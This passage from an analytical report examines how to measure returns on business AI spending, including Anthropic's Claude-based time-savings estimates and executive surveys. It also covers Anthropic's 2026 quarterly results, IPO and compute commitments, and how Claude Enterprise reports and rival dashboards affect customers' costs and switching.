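Anthropic has tried to fill in the counterfactual by having Claude estimate it. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), published that November, Claude read 100,000 conversations from the free and paid individual plans and made two estimates for each. The first was how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge and tools would need to do the task without AI. The second was how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. The saving is

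time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations and wages and estimated that the work would have cost about $55 per conversation without AI. Time savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In one extreme case, people spent 11 minutes developing teaching materials that Claude estimated would have taken 4.5 hours without AI.

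Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates in two ways. It first reworded the question about how long a task would take without help and ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, which shows that Claude was consistent but not that it was accurate. The second test compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The rank correlation was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's result is respectable given that it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the project. The developers did clearly better on a measure that also reflects how far apart the times are, with a correlation of 0.67 against Claude's 0.46. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, with more overestimates overall.

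These tests covered only the estimates of how long tasks take without AI. Anthropic says it has no real-world data to validate the time estimates for the conversations. It told Claude to allow for time spent reviewing answers or running code elsewhere, but Claude could only guess at this from the conversation. Anthropic therefore warns that the study can't account for work people do after the chat ends, and that the savings are probably somewhat overstated.

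Time spent checking and rewriting Claude's work could greatly reduce the saving. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80%, but it falls to 47% if the user then spends another half hour checking and rewriting the result. Anthropic notes that earlier randomized trials mostly found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that some found AI made people slower. It suggests that this extra work, or the older models used in those trials, may explain the difference.

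The comparison with a competent professional also assumes that someone would have done the task anyway, and users choose the tasks where they expect Claude to help most.

The method is more useful for comparing tasks or following a trend than for calculating ROI. Saving 80% of $55 is $44 per conversation, so if the tokens cost $1, the ROI would be 4,300%, a figure that should make a finance department suspicious. The method has spread beyond Anthropic. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses the same pair of estimates, expressed as a ratio, to calculate a daily figure for each person.

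### How many companies see a return

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is among the most careful. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels run by central banks. Staff verified the identities of the American participants, who were unpaid. Both are advantages over paid online surveys, where many supposed executives can be impostors.

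Of the executives, 89% said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. An earlier version of the paper put the share of firms reporting no effect at "over 80%". On average, the executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29%, and they expected a further 1.4% over the next three years.

The 89% figure covers all the firms surveyed, but only 69% of them used AI. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, about 16% of users reported one. Many respondents would also have overlooked a small gain. Suppose a company with a payroll of $80 million spends $150,000 a year on AI and becomes 0.3% more productive. If the gain is worth 0.3% of payroll, or $240,000, the ROI is 60%, but an executive could easily report no impact. The survey also predates most of the growth in spending on agents in 2026.

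A second academic survey had more positive results. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* reports productivity gains among US companies, with the largest effects in finance and high-skill services. The respondents were 734 senior financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, according to *Perspectives from Around the World 236*, a column published by the Japanese research institute RIETI. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because the average gain can be positive even if most companies report none.

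Consultancies and AI companies have asked about returns more directly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) covers 2,145 senior leaders at companies with at least $50 million in revenue. *Execs see AI value, but ROI is still elusive* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a Google Cloud survey, and ITPro reports on a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC. Anthropic surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*.

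| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson | AI brings value | More than 80% |
| Anthropic | AI agents have delivered a measurable return | 80% |
| KPMG | AI delivers "meaningful business value" | 76% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI has added to operating profit | 37% |
| Gibson | AI brings a return on investment | 25% |
| ITPro | AI has both cut costs and raised revenue | 12% |
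| KPMG | The company has reached the "established ROI" stage | 7% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit and has had a significant impact | 6% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in the questions. KPMG asked respondents to choose which of six stages best described their company, and "established ROI" was the last. A company could be earning a good return and still choose the stage before it, "driving adoption", so the 93% that did not choose the last stage are not necessarily losing money. The definition of the last stage refers to "meaningful business outcomes with tangible growth opportunity" and doesn't mention costs.

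The 80% figure in the survey by Anthropic, which sells AI tools, may partly reflect who answered, because technical leaders often choose these tools themselves.

In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, more than twice the share who saw any effect on profit. If ten employees each save four hours a week, for example, the company gains the equivalent of one full-time worker, but its profit rises only if it uses those hours to sell more or spend less.

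The advisory firm Teneo asked the survey question closest to the ROI formula. Fewer than half of the chief executives it surveyed said their current AI projects had returned more than they cost, according to Business Report's *Survey finds a growing gap between AI enthusiasm and performance*. Nearly seven in ten still planned to spend more on AI in 2026.

In the first quarter of 2026, one in four companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, reported at least one quantifiable effect of AI, up from 13% a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *1 in 4 S&P 500 Companies Can Now Prove AI Pays*. The share was 42% in technology and 40% in finance. The title overstates the finding, because a quantifiable effect could be hours saved or calls answered, with no costs subtracted. Companies also choose which figures to give investors and are unlikely to volunteer bad ones.

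### The claim that 95% get nothing

A July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a research group at the MIT Media Lab, found that 95% of organizations saw no return on $30 billion to $40 billion of AI spending, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025).

The same article quotes a different claim from the report, that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". This figure is a share of pilots, not organizations. If a company runs twenty pilots and one earns millions, only 5% of its pilots have succeeded by this measure, but the company may have made a large profit on the whole program. The threshold of "millions" also excludes small pilots with high returns. A pilot that costs $50,000 and brings in $200,000 has an ROI of 300% but would not count.

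The report describes most of the other pilots as having no measurable effect on profit and loss. That description would fit any pilot whose effect the company never measured, even one that made money.

The evidence was also thin for such a broad claim. PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail as learning gap widens* reports that the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of companies. If the 5% referred to the 52 organizations, it would be two or three of them.

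The statistic is well over a year old and mostly describes pilots with earlier tools. It is reasonable evidence that many companies couldn't point to a financial gain in 2025, but a poor estimate of how many have one in late 2026.

### Savings that need no overall ROI

Smart reports can be worth using even if a company never calculates an ROI for Claude. Suppose a report shows that 40 sessions a month fail because nobody has set up a connector. Each failure wastes $6 of tokens and 15 minutes of an employee's time, worth $15, so the failures cost $840 a month. An administrator sets up the connector in two hours, at a cost of $120. Claude may have overcounted the failures, but even if only a third of them were real, the work would pay for itself in the first month.

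The counterfactual is also much easier to estimate here, because the sessions would probably have kept failing without the repair. The company can count the failures again a month later and doesn't need a comparison team.

The same argument applies to repeated tasks. If a report shows that 30 employees each write their own instructions for the same weekly summary, a shared skill could save most of that effort. Anthropic presents the reports largely as a way to find good work in one team and repeat it in others. Companies seem to need this help. Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, reports that a Deloitte study found some firms are finally seeing returns but don't know what works.

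KPMG offers some indirect support. Among organizations that could fully see what their AI cost to run, 15% reported established ROI, compared with 3% of the rest. Tracking costs may have helped them cut waste. But good management of AI may explain both the tracking and the returns, and a company that doesn't know its costs can hardly claim an ROI.

Fixes like these make Claude cheaper to use, but they don't show whether the work was worth doing. A team could set up every connector and use a skill to produce its weekly summary more efficiently, even if managers never read it. Uber has made its requests cheaper but hasn't linked them to better products.

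A company can get closer to an answer by testing its spending limits. Suppose 100 developers reach a $200 monthly limit, and the company raises it to $400 for 50 of them, chosen at random. If the developers with the higher limit each spend $150 more and complete half a task more than the others, on average, and a task is worth $400, the extra $150 produces $200 of work, an ROI of 33%. With only 50 people per group, the company would need to run the test for several months. The test would measure the return on raising the limit, which is mainly what a manager needs to know when deciding on a request for a higher one. It would not show whether Claude as a whole is worth the money.

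## Did Anthropic reach an operating profit, and did it last?

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and went back to a loss in the third. From April to June it earned $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. From July to September its revenue grew to $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. (Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before financing items and tax.)

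Usage-based services brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The surge in usage that emptied Uber's budget by April therefore helped Anthropic's sales. But Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude, and in the third quarter that cost grew faster than revenue.

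### How the figures became public

Anthropic confidentially filed draft IPO documents on 1 June. At the time, it expected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

In August, Bloomberg News saw documents that Anthropic was showing to prospective investors. They showed preliminary second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion, compared with $787 million a year earlier, and positive adjusted operating income (Fortune, 2026). Adjusted operating income excludes some costs, mainly stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. A company can have a positive adjusted figure and still make an operating loss, so the documents did not yet establish that Anthropic had made an operating profit.

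Anthropic confirmed the operating profit on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the second quarter of 2026 was the only one of the six quarters in the filing with an operating profit. The profit was $974 million, 74% higher than Anthropic had expected.

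The S-1 left the third-quarter results blank. Anthropic added unaudited results in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amendment at length.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,731 million | $11,555 million | $16,956 million |
| Operating income | −$1,667 million | $974 million | −$567 million |
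| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating income | about −$600 million | about $2,200 million | $2,463 million |

The first-quarter figures are calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the first half. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost $1,667 million in the first. The second quarter was the only profitable one of the three, and the operating loss for the nine months to September was $1.26 billion.

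Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives an adjusted margin of 19% for the second quarter, which works out to a profit of about $2.2 billion. Subtracting that from the first-half total of $1.62 billion leaves a first-quarter loss of about $600 million, even on the adjusted measure.

In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) predicted in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Whether they were right depends on the measure of profit. Adjusted operating income was more than $1.4 billion above that figure, while operating income was almost $1.6 billion below it.

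### A $1.6 billion profit and an $80.7 billion loss

For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. All three describe the same six months but count different costs:

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| **Adjusted operating income** | **1.6** |
| Costs left out of the adjusted figure | −2.3 |
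| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Other expense | −8.8 |
| Remaining items, probably mostly interest earned | about +1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

(The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The $2.3 billion difference between the adjusted figure and the operating loss consists mainly of pay in shares and charitable gifts. Pay in shares uses no cash, but it is still a cost because employees accept the shares in place of salary, and every new share reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

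Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on personnel in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*), including $1.07 billion in stock-based pay (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*). The adjusted figure excludes this stock-based pay, which is more than 60% of what Anthropic spent on its staff. It is useful for following the rest of the business from quarter to quarter, but it overstates what is left for shareholders.

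The $72.4 billion is a different kind of item because it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 million to a company worth $10 billion, on a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value triples, the note is worth $300 million. The company records the extra $200 million as an expense, although it has paid nobody. Its other shareholders bear the cost because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

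The same thing happened to Anthropic on a much larger scale as its valuation rose. Parekh explains that the $8.8 billion of other expense also came from changes in estimated value, in this case of agreements to sell notes. Neither amount shows whether Claude earns more than it costs to run.

The third quarter had the same pattern, with a net loss of $23.3 billion, $21.9 billion of which came from revaluing notes and similar instruments. Without the revaluation, the loss would have been about $1.4 billion. In *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, Rubio-Licht (2026) mistakenly attributes the net loss largely to computing costs.

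A fourth measure is cash flow, which was positive in the first half of the year. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion and it spent $482 million on equipment and buildings, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. This means Anthropic wasn't using up its investors' money to keep the business running. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also cites the positive cash flow as evidence that Anthropic is profitable, but that goes too far because Anthropic had an operating loss in the same half-year. Cash flow can be positive despite a loss because it excludes pay in shares and can include money that customers have paid in advance.

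### Why the profit came and went

Anthropic's largest expense is compute, the chips and data-center capacity it uses to train and run its models. The company tracks how much revenue it earns for each dollar of this expense:

| | First quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.38 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute expense | about $0.94 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
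| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

By Tully's figures, the ratio was still below 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic then became profitable because revenue grew far faster than compute expense. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, while compute expense was four times as high.

In the third quarter, revenue rose by 47% and compute expense by 77%. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. This time demand was higher than expected, so Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic says in the amendment that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

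The $5 billion that Deutscher calls a charge was the full price of capacity that Anthropic used, and only the premium over the long-term price was an extra cost. Anthropic describes the premium without giving a figure, but the published ratios allow a rough estimate. If Anthropic had still earned $2.08 per dollar of compute, its third-quarter compute would have cost $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion, and it would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. Short-term prices would have to be about 50% above long-term ones to explain the $1.7 billion difference on their own. The true premium could be lower if Anthropic also used more compute for research, since the ratio counts compute for training new models as well as for serving customers.

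The other cause Anthropic gives is $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, an 8% margin similar to the second quarter's. On these figures, neither cause alone would have produced a loss. The donation charges explain more of the swing in operating income, but the compute costs matter more for judging the business, because Anthropic can't serve its customers without compute.

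Part of the loss also came from lower prices, which saved customers money. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. That is slightly more than the whole operating loss, though customers might have used Claude less at the old prices.

The news site TechCrunch, which Dina cites, thought the fall in the ratio was more likely a blip than a lasting problem. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, its program of dedicated data centers, as these come into service. But between the second and third quarters, Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue and $4.3 billion of compute expense, or only $1.26 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute. If that continued, the ratio would keep falling.

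Anthropic may keep paying for expensive capacity for several more quarters. It doesn't name the supplier of its short-term compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX earned $5,028 million in the third quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. The two companies' figures match closely, but neither company's filing connects them.

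Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill from July to September. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run until January and March 2027. Anthropic could then switch to cheaper capacity if it has found some, but SpaceX could also withdraw its capacity before a replacement is ready.

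### Commitments of about $900 billion

To avoid buying at short notice again, Anthropic has promised to buy or lease an enormous amount of capacity. The amendment of 2 November put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments stretch over almost two decades:

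| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion |

Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which are not in these totals.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from arrangements that one side can terminate or that begin only if certain conditions are met. The other $681.6 billion, about 76%, comes from arrangements without these terms. Tully gives a lower figure for what Anthropic cannot cancel, about $441 billion, but he counted only seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

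The conditional part gives Anthropic less freedom than it might seem to, because many of the conditions concern the supplier. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic would then owe less, but it would also lose the capacity and might have to replace it at short-term prices. Almost none of the conditional spending is due soon. The earlier amendment showed $69.8 billion due by September 2027, of which only $4.3 billion was conditional or terminable.

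Anthropic warns in its S-1 that much of its usage-based revenue is not backed by long-term contracts. If Enterprise customers lower their spending limits, which they can do at any time, Anthropic still has to pay for data centers.

### Can revenue keep up?

By a rough calculation, Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by about 17% every quarter to break even over the next year. Its operating costs apart from compute were $7.7 billion in the third quarter, or $30.6 billion a year at the same rate. Adding the $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027 brings the total to about $101 billion. Annual revenue at the third quarter's level would be $68 billion.

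This treats each payment as a cost in the year it falls due. In practice, Anthropic will spread the cost of some equipment over several years, which makes it easier to break even. But its staff and other costs will probably grow, and it may need more compute than it has booked.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates two paths for revenue over the same 12 months. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, it reaches $193.6 billion, almost twice the break-even figure. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If each quarter's growth rate continues to be about a third of the previous quarter's, revenue reaches only $81.7 billion and Anthropic loses roughly $20 billion. Neither path is a forecast, but the gap between them shows that a few quarters of very fast growth are a poor guide to the next four.

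Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that Anthropic can easily pay for its compute if demand keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle to meet its commitments if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation.

Optimists can point to Anthropic's reserves, which totaled $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz notes that the company had spent very little of the money it had raised, and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The third-quarter loss came partly from having too little long-term capacity, which is less worrying than having too few customers.

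Pessimists can point to the price cuts, and to Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who had violated its usage policy. Anthropic may lose some of that revenue if it enforces the policy more strictly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring. Buying too little sends customers to competitors, and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. That is cautious if its range of scenarios is realistic, but he said this before Anthropic had signed many of its present commitments.

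A bad year would hurt Anthropic but probably not endanger it, given its reserves. The greater risk is from October 2027 to the end of 2030, when its commitments average about $117 billion a year. To earn even the third quarter's $1.72 for each of those dollars, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue, three times its current pace.

### The November share sale

The risk didn't put investors off. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The next day, Anthropic (2026) raised the number to 980 million and set the price at $83. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November.

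The banks running the sale also used their full option to buy more shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC.

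Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Anthropic keeps about $117 billion after fees. That would cover all the commitments due by September 2027 and leave $46 billion, but it is only 13% of the $900.9 billion committed in total.

Several of the private buyers sell computing equipment or capacity to Anthropic, and some also help it pay for these purchases. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares and, Dina reports, has agreed to cover losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults. Google invested about $10 billion, but this reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google to $10 billion, from $20 billion. These arrangements make it easier for Anthropic to grow, but a fall in demand for Claude would hurt some suppliers as sellers, lenders and shareholders at once, just when Anthropic might need their help.

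The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7% above the sale price. The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That was less than the $2 trillion some had expected, but well above the $965 billion valuation at which Anthropic raised money in May. The new valuation is about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect much larger profits than the second quarter's $974 million.

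Anthropic told investors in the S-1 to expect slower revenue growth, possibly much slower. Its first results as a public company will cover the fourth quarter, which ends on 31 December.

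## What does Anthropic gain from the tools, and what do its rivals offer?

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, and its growth depends on their staying and spending more. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. These customers paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, roughly $230 each. Tully puts the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year earlier at 950.

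### Large customers and cloud marketplaces

Within that group, more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion, though none exceeded 10%.

Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers seems to be falling. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025. Sacra's figures put the top five customers at 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and imply about 29% in the first half if the same five customers led in both periods.

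Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies has grown. Sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms rose from 11% of revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters figures cited by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. McEachran gives 48% for the first nine months of 2026. The platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. At that rate, they would keep about $2.6 billion of the nine months' sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud marketplaces and also compete with Anthropic for users.

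Smart reports can help protect only part of this revenue, because they don't cover companies that build their own products on Anthropic's API or customers that run Claude through their own cloud provider. None of these figures shows how much Claude Enterprise brings in.

### Net revenue retention of 900%

Investors measure how much existing customers increase their spending with net revenue retention. The usual definition is

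net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers ÷ last year's revenue from the same customers

Take a seller with three customers who each paid $100,000 last year. This year one has left, one still pays $100,000 and one pays $500,000. Net revenue retention is $600,000 ÷ $300,000 = 200%, even though a third of the customers left. A new fourth customer wouldn't affect the figure.

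Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were together paying nine times as much. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion. As a rough estimate, if the 900% applied to all of it, those customers would have paid about $12.5 billion, or nearly three-quarters, of the $17.0 billion Anthropic earned a year later.

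The 900% figure doesn't show how many customers left, and it can't stay so high for long. After two more years at that rate, a customer spending $1 million a year would be spending $81 million a year.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of these customers' contracts also let them reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has therefore been offering cheaper tokens to enterprises that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace, while Anthropic's commitments to suppliers run for almost two decades.

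### When does exposing waste pay?

Some customers had begun to doubt the spending by the middle of the year. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

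A smart report gives Claude's supporters inside a company evidence to show the finance department, and Anthropic keeps the revenue if that evidence persuades the department to renew. Anthropic lists "Bring evidence to renewals" among the uses of the reports and suggests taking a per-team view of adoption, cost and output into a budget conversation.

A report that exposes waste could reduce Anthropic's revenue. A customer that spends $1 million a year might find $200,000 of waste in a report and cut it. If the customer would have renewed anyway, Anthropic loses $200,000 a year. But if there was a 30% chance that the customer would leave because it couldn't see what it was getting, Anthropic could expect only $700,000 without the report. With the bill cut to $800,000, Anthropic can expect more than that if the report lowers the chance of leaving to less than 12.5%.

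Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to reveal waste to customers who might leave, but less reason to reveal it to satisfied customers who overspend. Its shortage of compute is a further reason to reveal waste, because wasted sessions use capacity it has had to buy at high short-term prices.

Minimum-spend contracts change the customer's incentives too. A company that has promised to spend $1 million saves nothing by cutting its usage to $800,000 before the contract ends, so it will probably look for other work to give Claude. The report is more useful to the company just before renewal, when it can negotiate a lower minimum.

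### What the recommendations favor

Anthropic's published examples of recommendations mostly favor more or better use of Claude. When it introduced the features, Anthropic described customers' next step as expanding Claude's work "to every team". The help page suggests five uses for a report: attaching costs to work, finding a missing connector, turning repeated work into a skill, sharing good examples and supporting a renewal. None of the five involves choosing a cheaper model or stopping a task that isn't worth its cost.

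A recommendation can reduce the cost of each task and still increase the bill. If 30 employees each spend $2 on a weekly summary, the company pays $60 a week. A shared skill that cuts the cost to $1.50 saves $15 a week. But if 200 more employees start using the skill, the weekly bill rises to $345. The extra spending may be worthwhile, but only if the new summaries are useful.

The report's controls also favor spending. An administrator with billing permission can use them to raise a limit, but Anthropic mentions no similar shortcut for lowering one or changing the default model.

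In its training lessons and cost guides, Anthropic recommends cheaper default models and caps on effort. A customer looking for waste can also start from the report's ranking of sessions by cost. Anthropic's examples don't show how often Claude recommends a cheaper model without being asked.

An administrator can save a question such as "Which workstreams could use a cheaper model without losing quality?" in a template, so every report addresses it. The company should then test the answer by running some of those tasks on both models and having staff compare the results without knowing which model produced which.

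### Do workflows tie customers to Claude?

Nicholas Albarran of Jellyfish, quoted by TechCrunch, argues that established workflows make it costly to switch to another vendor. TechCrunch also compares smart reports to a light version of on-site engineering help. AI companies send engineers to some large customers to study how they work and build tools around it. A smart report covers a little of that study, but the customer still has to build the tools. Because it needs no visiting engineer, Anthropic can offer it to customers too small to justify one.

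A customer that follows the recommendations ends up with more skills, connectors and repository rules made for Claude. It can move much of this to a rival's product, because skills consist largely of written instructions and many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a standard created by Anthropic that OpenAI and Google also support. Testing everything with a different model and retraining employees would cost more than moving the material.

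For a company with 200 skills and 500 users, those costs might look like this:

| Cost of switching | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Testing skills | 200 × 2 hours × $60 | $24,000 |
| Retraining employees | 500 × 3 hours × $60 | $90,000 |
| Total | | $114,000 |

If the company spends $1 million a year on Claude and a rival would do the same work for 15% less, switching would save $150,000 a year and pay for itself in about nine months. With a 3% saving, that would take nearly four years, and most companies wouldn't bother. Such workflows protect Anthropic from slightly cheaper rivals but not from much cheaper or better ones.

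Companies also don't have to switch completely. Sacra says many use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing contract-review product, according to a November Forbes report that Sacra cites. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. 程 (2026) notes in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* that Cursor and GitHub Copilot both let users choose among several vendors' models. Some investors have guessed that these were Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025, which Anthropic hasn't named.

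Spellbook, Cursor and GitHub can switch models unusually easily because they own the software between their users and the model, so thousands of people don't have to learn a new product. Albarran's argument is more plausible for a company whose employees work in Claude itself, though there are exceptions. The Verge reported that Microsoft began moving its engineers from Claude Code to its own GitHub tool in May.

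The third quarter was a partial test of how firmly customers are attached to Claude. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI then, partly because users disliked several versions of its Opus model and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, but its revenue still rose by 47%, so customers did not leave en masse. They may have stayed because their workflows depended on Claude, or because they still preferred it for much of their work.

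Customers change models quickly within Claude. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Moving to a newer Claude model is much easier than moving to another vendor, but a company that has learned to test new models twice a year can also test a rival's.

### What rivals offer

OpenAI, Microsoft, GitHub and Google all give business customers usage statistics. The table compares Anthropic's tools with theirs, mostly as those companies documented them in 2025. These products change often, so a buyer should check the current versions.

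| Product | Describes work by reading conversations | Estimates time or money saved | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | Yes, from a sample | No | Yes, by group |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No, counts users, messages and tools | No | One pool of credits for the organization |
| Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard | No, counts actions | Yes, both | No, most users have a flat-fee license |
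| GitHub Copilot | No, counts use and code | No | Yes |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | No, counts users and use by app | No | No, the subscription includes it |

Smart reports are the only tool in the table meant to show what the work was about. An administrator with only a usage count might learn that the sales team sent 4,000 messages, but not whether they were about proposals or travel plans. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can build something similar, because OpenAI lets them export conversations for compliance purposes and analyze them with other software. This takes work and raises the same privacy problems as a smart report.

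Microsoft goes furthest toward ROI. Its dashboard counts what employees do with Copilot, such as summarizing a meeting, and multiplies the actions by time estimates from Microsoft's research to get "Copilot assisted hours". It then applies an hourly rate, which was $72 by default in 2025 and which customers can change:

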